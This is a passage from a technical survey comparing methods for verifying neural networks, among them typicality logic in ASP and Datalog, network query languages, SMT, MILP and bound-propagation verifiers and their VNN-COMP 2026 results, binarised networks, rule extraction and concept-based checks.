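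One likely reason is that many of the properties were false. If some input raises the output to degree 1 and violates the property, the solver can stop as soon as it finds that input, since no other input can have a higher degree. Alviano and colleagues do not report how many properties held, but they used the same property throughout, T(O) ⊑ I₁ ⊔ I₂ ≥ 0.5, which requires typical inputs for output O to have a value of at least 0.5 in one of the first two input units. Random weights give these two units no special role, so a network with 80 inputs probably has a counterexample.

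Proving a property can take much longer. The trained happiness network had 17 inputs and about 2,100 connections, close to the second-smallest size in the test, but the solver ran for hours on two of its properties without an answer. Results for random weights therefore do not reliably predict how long a proof will take on a trained network.

The smallest networks can be checked without a solver, by trying every combination of input values. With 5 degrees, there are about 9.8 million combinations, and running a network with 580 edges on all of them takes about 5.7 billion multiplications. A modern computer can do this in seconds, whereas the order encoding took 139 seconds on average and failed on one network in ten. Networks with 20 or more inputs have at least 95 trillion combinations, so trying them all is impractical.

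The paper's prose states the query backwards, as whether O is true whenever I₁ or I₂ is true. For example, a network that accepts an input whenever I₁, I₂ or I₃ is on satisfies the prose description but violates the formula, because an input with only I₃ on can be a typical case of O.

### What the language can and cannot express

A property can set a threshold on a combination of units or, for a record, on a conditional probability. It can also compare two units. Under Gödel's implication, A ⊑ B ≥ 1 means that no input belongs to A to a higher degree than to B, so "No face scores higher for fear than for surprise" can be written as fear ⊑ surprise ≥ 1.

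Every part of such a formula describes the same input, so the language cannot relate one input to another. It cannot express "a small change to the photograph never changes the answer" or "raising the applicant's income never lowers the credit score", because both compare the network's outputs on two inputs. Roles could express the link between the two inputs, but the checks use a fragment without roles.

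For entailment, a user might be able to get round this by putting two copies of the network into one knowledge base, so that each individual represents a pair of inputs, and adding units that measure the differences. This squares the size of the search space. For 17 inputs with six degrees each, it would grow from 17 trillion to about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations.

The language also does not allow one typicality operator inside another. Giordano and Theseider Dupré rule out nesting, and so does *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*. But a nested concept can have a useful meaning. In the stop-sign table, T(S ⊓ F) picks out the clearest case of a faded stop sign, x3, with redness 1/5. T(T(S) ⊓ F) would pick out the most faded of the typical stop signs, x2, with redness 3/5. On a record, the obstacle is the definition of the logic rather than the amount of computation, since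 the Datalog rules could evaluate the inner concept first and treat the result like any other concept.

Checking is also limited by the vocabulary available for stating properties. The inputs of an image classifier are usually the brightness values of single pixels, and no simple combination of them corresponds to "raised lip corner". Someone has to supply the concept by identifying a hidden unit that responds to it or by running a separate detector, such as OpenFace in the emotion study. A record can include the detector's output as an extra column, but the check then also depends on the detector's errors. Checking entailment would require including the detector's weights in the knowledge base, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

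### Query languages for networks

Database theorists have studied more expressive languages for querying trained models. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Báez and colleagues, 2021) introduced FOIL, a first-order logic for classifiers with yes-or-no features. Its variables range over partial instances, in which some features may be unset. FOIL has one predicate for "the model classifies this instance as positive" and another for "this partial instance is contained in that one".

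With these two predicates, a query can find features of a rejected loan application that would lead to rejection whatever the other features were. The answer is a partial instance made up of some of the application's feature values, and the model rejects every completion of it. The typicality language cannot express this relation between many inputs. FOIL has no degrees of class membership, however, so it cannot identify the clearest cases of a class.

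FOIL's expressiveness can make queries hard to evaluate. With 17 features there are 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, partial instances. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) points out that the structure FOIL describes can be exponentially larger than the decision tree it comes from. The 2021 paper proves that some queries are intractable even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to interpret. It also identifies a restricted form of FOIL that is tractable for perceptrons, which are networks with a single computing unit.

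Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, work with real numbers and compare two languages. The first, FO(**R**), treats the network as a black box. Its formulas can mention the network's function F and quantify over all real numbers, so robustness around an input a becomes "for all x, if x is within ε of a, then F(x) is within δ of F(a)". Typicality fits into this language as well. If C(x) and D(x) are the degrees of input x, then T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α is the formula

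$$\forall x\,\Big[\big(C(x) > 0 \,\wedge\, \forall y\; C(y) \le C(x)\big) \rightarrow D(x) \ge \alpha\Big]$$

where x and y range over all permitted inputs. The inner "for all y" makes x a typical case.

Grohe and colleagues recall that an algorithm can evaluate every FO(**R**) query on a ReLU network, because such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Given the formula above, typicality properties of feedforward ReLU networks are therefore decidable over the real numbers, without rounding. The sigmoid contains the exponential function, for which no such algorithm is known. Grohe and colleagues call the algorithms for FO(**R**) notoriously complex and use the language mainly as a benchmark of expressiveness.

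The second language in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026), FO(SUM), treats the network as a weighted graph. It quantifies over units instead of inputs and can add up weights, much like an SQL query. It can express structural properties, such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million units. The paper also uses it to find connections that don't affect the output for a given input, by comparing the output with and without each connection.

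For networks with a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express every FO(**R**) query that uses only linear arithmetic. Grohe adds that evaluating any fixed FO(SUM) query takes at most polynomial time in the size of the network. The typicality formula uses only linear arithmetic if C and D are built with minimum, maximum and 1 − a. Under these restrictions, one can therefore check a typicality property over all real inputs in time polynomial in the number of hidden units. The exponent depends on the depth and the number of inputs, so the check may be impractical for 17 inputs.

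Fixing the number of inputs does not make checking tractable if the depth can grow. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network ever has a non-zero output is NP-hard even with one input and one output. They encode a truth assignment in the binary digits of a single number, so that 0.101 means "true, false, true", and build a network that evaluates a formula on those digits. Rounding the input removes this difficulty. With n = 5, a single input has only six possible values, so one can try them all.

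FO(SUM) has no recursion, so it cannot compute the output of a network whose depth is unknown. Grohe and colleagues add recursion in a Datalog-like syntax. Unrestricted recursion can square a number at every layer and reach $2^{2^d}$ after $d$ layers, which is too long to write down in polynomial time. They therefore forbid multiplying two recursively computed values, and prove that queries in the restricted language take polynomial time.

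The restricted language can express the whole check on recorded inputs. A program could compute every unit's activation for every stimulus from the weights, round it by comparing the total with the cut points, and then find the typical cases. The program of Bartoli and colleagues, by contrast, needs the activations as facts. Such a program in the restricted language could not decide entailment over all rounded inputs unless P = NP, because entailment is NP-hard even with three degrees.

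## Comparison with other ways of verifying networks

Most neural network verifiers treat the inputs as real numbers and check strict properties. In the standard problem, the verifier is given a trained network $f$, a region $X$ of inputs, and a linear condition on the outputs, and it must determine whether the output of $f$ meets the condition for every input in $X$. $X$ is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each input variable.

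The best-known case is local robustness. Take an image that the network puts in class $y$, and let $X$ contain every image that differs from it by at most some radius $r$ in each pixel. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the condition as

$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every class } i \text{ and every } x \in X$$

which means that no permitted change lets another class score higher. They call a verifier sound if every property it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts every true property. Each is easy to achieve alone. A program that accepts nothing is sound, and a program that tries a thousand random inputs and accepts the property unless one of them is a counterexample is complete.

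### Why the problem is NP-complete

A ReLU is either active and passes on its total unchanged, or inactive and outputs 0. Once these phases are fixed for all the units, the network is a linear function, and a computer can quickly look for a counterexample by solving a system of linear inequalities (a linear program). The difficulty is the number of combinations of phases. The ACAS Xu networks, a common test case, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs, which allows $2^{300}$ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

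In their 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because the phases that a counterexample produces are a short proof that one exists, which anyone can check by fixing those phases and solving a single linear program.

Verifying a ReLU network is as hard as any problem in NP, because a logical formula can be turned into a network. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃, the unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so with 0/1 inputs it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Fractional inputs could bring y₁ to 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a second output y₂ sums ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over the variables.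 Each term is 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built on the same idea, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, so NP-completeness does not predict how hard a particular network will be to verify. NP-completeness also doesn't distinguish these verifiers from the ASP method, since that method also needs only a constant number of NP queries when the number of degrees is fixed.

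### Three families of solver

A tiny network is enough to compare the methods. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and one output y = p + q, which equals |x|. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices, here the phases, with a procedure for a particular theory, here linear arithmetic. To test the property, the solver looks for an input with y > 1. If only p is active, then y = x, and if only q is active, then y = −x. Neither value can exceed 1. If both or neither are active, x and y must be 0. None of the four combinations allows y > 1, so the property holds.

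Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is designed to avoid visiting every branch. At each point in the search, it temporarily relaxes the ReLU equations and minimises the total amount by which they fail (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). If that total reaches 0, Marabou has found a counterexample. Otherwise it splits on the unit that affects the total most. The procedure is sound and complete for networks made of linear pieces. Marabou can also produce a proof that no counterexample exists, which a separate program checks step by step, but this option does not yet work with all its other features.

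Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) describes the phases with whole-number variables. Suppose a ReLU's total $u$ lies between a negative bound $l$ and a positive bound $h$. The encoding gives the unit a variable $z$, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, and defines its output $v$ by four inequalities:

$$v \ge 0,\qquad v \ge u,\qquad v \le h z,\qquad v \le u - l(1-z)$$

If $z = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $v = u$. If $z = 0$, the first and third force $v = 0$. The solver first lets $z$ take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program, and then branches on $z$ where necessary. Because MILP is an optimisation method, it can also compute the largest possible $y$ directly. The method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues warn that MILP solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

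Bound propagation starts from the limits on the inputs and computes limits layer by layer. In the example, p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2. This is true but too weak, because it ignores that p and q cannot both be large. Linear bounds express the limits on p and q in terms of x. On this interval, p is at most (x + 1)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without examining any phases.

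Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, since the bounds may stay too loose to prove a true property. Branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks by splitting the problem in two whenever the bounds are inconclusive and computing tighter bounds for each half. In the example, even interval arithmetic succeeds after a split at x = 0, because each half then has a hidden unit that is always 0. A sigmoid has no separate phases to enumerate, so splitting tightens the bounds but may never finish if the property holds with no margin.

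α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, belongs to this family. The α part adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make them as tight as possible. The β part feeds the constraints from each split back into the bounds. Both run on a graphics processor, which can work on many subproblems at once.

### What the verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks. Excluding safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved 91 per cent.

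The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
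| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 (image classification) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but the transformers' attention layers combine inputs in ways that are harder to bound. Some of the VGG16 properties also let only a single pixel vary. On networks trained to be certifiably robust, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances, about the same share as on the transformers, but that benchmark deliberately includes instances on which α,β-CROWN had previously timed out.

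Most of the image benchmarks test robustness in a small region around one image. The benchmark on safety certificates is closer to verifying a conditional property, because it covers a controller's entire state space. Other benchmarks check that a controller is stable, that a power system stays within its limits, or that the predicted lifetime of an aircraft part lies in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in theirs. The aircraft property is an if-then statement about named inputs, much like the properties of facial expressions, but it must hold in every case.

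The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, also lets a property use the same network several times and so compare two inputs, which the typicality language cannot do. The 2026 competition included 50 instances about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools refuted all 50.

Marabou came second in 2023 but did not take part in 2026. Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

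### Wrong answers and floating-point arithmetic

Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong answers, or counterexamples that failed the check, for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate's developer traced much of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A false report that a property holds can be detected only if the correct answer is known in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN did. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the properties that had one, and they caution that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

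Rounding in computer arithmetic causes a subtler problem, because a network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds up its terms. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. Under the 2026 rules, the outputs for borderline counterexamples are recomputed in a fixed software environment. If an output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample gets its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof.

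Szász and colleagues argue that this goes beyond borderline cases. A typical verifier proves a property of an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but users run the network in floating-point arithmetic on particular hardware. The researchers built networks whose behaviour depends on the numerical precision or the order of operations, and every verifier they tested certified some property that a deployed copy could violate. Because they designed these networks to mislead verifiers, the experiments show what an attacker could do but give little evidence of how often ordinary networks have the problem.

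The Datalog check reads activations from the running network, so if they are recorded on the hardware in use, the check involves no idealized network that could differ from the real one. The ASP encoding uses exact integer arithmetic, but it describes a rounded network that nobody deploys. The proof would apply directly if someone deployed the rounded network with integer arithmetic. With n = 5, though, rounding might reduce accuracy too much.

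### Typicality as two queries

A standard verifier has no typicality operator, but one can still use it to check T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α. The first step finds the highest degree of C in the region:

$$v^* = \max_{x \in X} C(x)$$

If v* is 0, the property holds vacuously. Otherwise, the second step looks for a counterexample among the inputs that come within a small distance ε of the maximum:

$$x \in X,\qquad C(x) \ge v^* - \varepsilon,\qquad D(x) < \alpha$$

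These are the two steps of the ASP procedure, with real numbers in place of degrees from $C_n$. A MILP solver can compute v* directly. A verifier that only answers yes or no can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If C lies between 0 and 1, seven questions of the form "Does any input reach at least t?" locate v* to within 0.01.

Compound concepts mostly translate into constraints that verifiers already accept. A threshold on "and" or "or" breaks down into thresholds on the parts, as in the order encoding, and negation, 1 − a, is linear. If D mentions only inputs, the second step is the standard problem on a smaller box. For example, to test whether typical happy faces show au6 ⊔ au12 ≥ 3/5, one limits both movements to values below 3/5 and checks whether the output for happiness can still come within ε of its maximum.

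A proof does not require the exact value of v*. Suppose a quick search finds an input with C = 0.86. Every typical input must then have C ≥ 0.86, so the property holds if no input with C ≥ 0.86 has D below α. An upper bound on C matters only if the verifier finds a counterexample, because it shows how far below the maximum the counterexample's C could be.

### Why ε is necessary

With continuous inputs and ε = 0, often only a single point counts as "typical". For example, the earlier unit C has weights 2 and −1 from inputs A and B and a bias of −0.1. If A and B can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, C reaches its maximum activation, about 0.870, only at A = 1 and B = 0. The property T(C) ⊑ A ≥ 1 is therefore true, but it describes only that point, which may not resemble any input in use. In floating-point arithmetic, a verifier can't reliably test whether an activation equals the maximum, so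 ε should at least exceed the numerical error.

With ε = 0.05, the typical inputs are those with C of at least 0.820. All of them have A above 0.8, so T(C) ⊑ A ≥ 4/5 holds and now covers a whole region of inputs. The property holds for any ε below 0.052, because the highest C among inputs with A at most 0.8 is about 0.818, at A = 0.8 and B = 0. This calculation compares the best case that has the property with the best case that lacks it, as in the ranked models of Lehmann and Magidor. The difference between the two is more informative than a report that the property holds.

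Rounding to $C_n$ has the same role as ε. With n = 5, the maximum of 0.870 rounds to 4/5, so an input to this unit counts as typical if C exceeds 0.7, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.17. The user of the ASP method does not choose this ε, because it depends on where the maximum falls between two cut points. If retraining lowered the maximum from 0.71 to 0.69, the corresponding ε would grow from 0.01 to 0.19, and many more inputs would count as typical although the network had hardly changed.

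Checking only a grid of rounded inputs can also miss exceptions. In the earlier example, T(C) ⊑ A ≥ 3/5 held for all 36 rounded inputs. It fails for real-valued inputs if typical still means that C's activation is above 0.7, because A = 0.5 and B = 0 give an activation of 0.711. This input is not on the grid, which has no values between 0.4 and 0.6.

A user who sets ε must also choose whether it applies to a unit's activation or to its total. If a sigmoid unit's largest total is 8, its largest activation is 0.9997, and applying ε = 0.05 to the activation admits every input whose total is above about 2.94. Applying it to the total admits only inputs whose total is above 7.95. A result should state both ε and the quantity it applies to, since neither choice is the correct meaning of "normally". A result from the logic-programming method should state n for the same reason.

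### Networks with binary weights

Some networks need no rounding because their values are discrete from the start. In a binarised network, weights and activations are restricted to −1 and +1, which saves memory and energy. Each unit then counts. A unit with weights +1, +1 and −1 from inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the statements "x₁ is +1", "x₂ is +1" and "x₃ is −1" are true. In propositional logic, this is

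$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$

Nina Narodytska and colleagues used such translations in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to turn a whole network into a formula for a satisfiability (SAT) solver. The formula describes the network exactly, so a proof has no rounding error.

Typicality would fit this setting well. The final output of a binarised unit is too coarse to rank members of the class, since they would all tie, as they do with n = 1. But if the weights and activations are whole numbers, the total before the last step is too, so it sorts inputs into levels without ε. A solver could find the highest level that any input reaches and then look for an exception there.

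A formula can also be used to count exceptions. A model counter computes how many assignments satisfy a formula, usually without listing them. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Teodora Baluta and colleagues, 2019) estimates such counts for binarised networks, with a guaranteed bound on the error at a chosen level of confidence. For a conditional property, a count would give the share of typical inputs that are exceptions. The exhaustive check of happy faces described earlier found this share to be 4 out of 1,446. A count has the same limits as the conditional probabilities computed on a record.

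Binarised networks can still be hard to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 45 robustness properties for three binarised traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the properties, and no tool proved any. Only three tools refuted any properties, and all three were general-purpose verifiers, so the result does not show how well a dedicated SAT encoding would do.

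### Extracting rules and checking those

Another approach replaces the network with a set of rules and reasons about the rules. Exceptions fit in naturally, because logic programs can express them with `not`. Suppose a unit for "flies" has weight 2 from "bird", weight −3 from "penguin" and a bias of −1, and fires if its total is positive. With inputs of 0 or 1, it fires only for birds that aren't penguins, so one rule describes it completely:

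```
flies :- bird, not penguin.
```

In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Trained Neural Networks* (2001), Artur d'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay developed a method for larger cases. It relies on the fact that raising an input with a positive weight never lowers a unit's output. Input combinations can therefore be ordered so that if a unit accepts one, it also accepts every higher one, and the algorithm can skip those. They prove that the extracted rules are sound and complete for regular networks, where such an order holds throughout. They split other networks into regular parts and combine the resulting rules in a way that preserves soundness.

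NeSyFOLD, which Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta published in 2024, extracts rules from a trained convolutional network that classifies images. It records each filter in the last convolutional layer as "on" or "off" for each image, then learns rules with exceptions that predict the class from these values. It gives each filter a readable name based on the parts of images that activate it. The rules form an answer set program that a person can read and a solver can query.

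These rules approximate the network, and their quality is usually measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. High fidelity is weak support for a conditional property. In the facial-expression study, only 45 of 1,194 test images were typical cases of fear. A rule set with 96 per cent fidelity could disagree with the network on all 45, and a proof about fear based on the rules would then be no evidence of how the network treats those images. The rules also give only a yes or a no, so they lose the order among members of a class. Testing the extracted rules against the network itself is co-NP-complete, as mentioned earlier.

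### Concepts from vision-language models

Properties of image classifiers are hard to state because the inputs are pixels. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Ravi Mangal, Nina Narodytska and colleagues state them using concepts from a second network, a vision-language model such as CLIP. Such a model converts images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, so the similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "metallic" measures how metallic the image looks.

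Their method learns a map from the classifier's internal representation into this shared space. A statement about concepts then becomes a constraint on the representation. For instance, one can check whether every representation in some region that the classifier labels "truck" is closer to "metallic" than to "ears". They tested this on a ten-class ResNet image classifier.

The check is small because it covers only the part of the classifier after the internal representation, but its result depends on more assumptions. The learned map has errors, CLIP's encoding of "metallic" may not match what the user means, and the region may contain representations that no image produces. The properties also allow no exceptions within the region. A user could add typicality with the two queries above, by first finding the highest score for "truck" among the permitted representations.

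### The methods side by side

| Method | Inputs covered | Guarantee | Properties | Exceptions | Access needed | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog on a record | recorded inputs | exact for the rounded record | fuzzy concepts and typicality | allowed below the top degree; counterexamples listed | activations of the units named | 2.9 million parameters |
| ASP on weights | all inputs on a grid | exact for the rounded network | fuzzy concepts and typicality | allowed below the top degree | all weights | 38,240 connections (random weights) |
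| SMT, MILP, branch and bound | all real inputs in a region | exact for the ideal network, if the tool is sound | linear constraints | none built in; two queries can add them | all weights | 138 million parameters |
| SAT and counting | all discrete inputs | exact, or a count with an error bound | propositional formulas | can be counted | all weights | 1.8 million parameters (refuted only, by general verifiers) |
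| Extracted rules | whatever the rules cover | depends on fidelity | logic programs | written into the rules | activations or weights | VGG16-based image classifiers |
| Vision-language concepts | a region of internal representations | depends on the learned map | comparisons between named concepts | none built in | internal representation, final layers and a second model | ResNet-based image classifier |

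The figures in the last column should not be used to rank the methods. The Datalog figure is almost no indication of difficulty, because the program is not given the parameters. The VGG16 result concerns small changes to single images, whereas the ASP tests searched the whole input space.

Alviano and colleagues compared their ASP encodings only with one another, and no ASP system took part in VNN-COMP 2026. Neither set of results therefore compares ASP with the competition's verifiers on the same network and property.

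Papi's doctoral project at Sapienza University of Rome, described in *Integrating and Reasoning with Data-Induced Information*, comes close to comparing ASP with other solvers. It combines several trained classifiers with rules about their classes, such as "no pregnant patient is male", and answers queries over all possible inputs. An ASP version handles moderately sized data but slows down as attributes and possible values are added. For a simpler rule language, SAT and SMT solvers handle much larger cases, and Marabou was considerably faster than general-purpose SMT solvers in early tests. The paper gives no running times, and the ASP version solves a harder problem than the others, so the difference in speed is not due to the solver alone.

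The pattern agrees with what *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) found in systems that combine neural networks with ASP. Timeouts are common with these systems, and more restricted languages such as Datalog tend to run faster. Rader and Russo recommend a simpler language for tasks that do not need ASP's expressive power.

### When each approach is the better choice

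Logic programming works best when the inputs have names and the user has many questions about them. In the study of facial expressions, a psychologist could write "typical happy faces show a raised lip corner" as one line, add a rule that excludes impossible faces, and get back the individual photographs that violate the property. The psychologist could then change the property by editing that line. With a standard verifier, the user would have to write a new pair of queries and choose ε for each class and condition. The Datalog version also works for networks that no verifier supports, since it needs only their activations.

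Continuous verifiers are the better choice if an exception between two grid points could do harm, or if the network is large. They prove properties of the network with its original weights, without rounding every layer, and their developers test them each year on shared problems where wrong answers lose points. Keeping the inputs continuous may also make the search easier. Linear bounds can rule out a whole box of inputs in one step, but they are looser after rounding, which replaces each smooth or piecewise-linear function with a step function.

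The smaller happiness network would be a good first test for a continuous verifier. It has fewer connections than the networks in safeNLP, for which α,β-CROWN solved every instance within 20 seconds. Those instances cover only small boxes around sentences, so verifying the happiness network over its whole input space could be much harder. But a continuous verifier could use two queries to attempt the four-movement property that the ASP solver left undecided at 3/5. The two tools might give different answers even if both were correct, because the ASP solver checks the rounded network and the continuous verifier would check the original.
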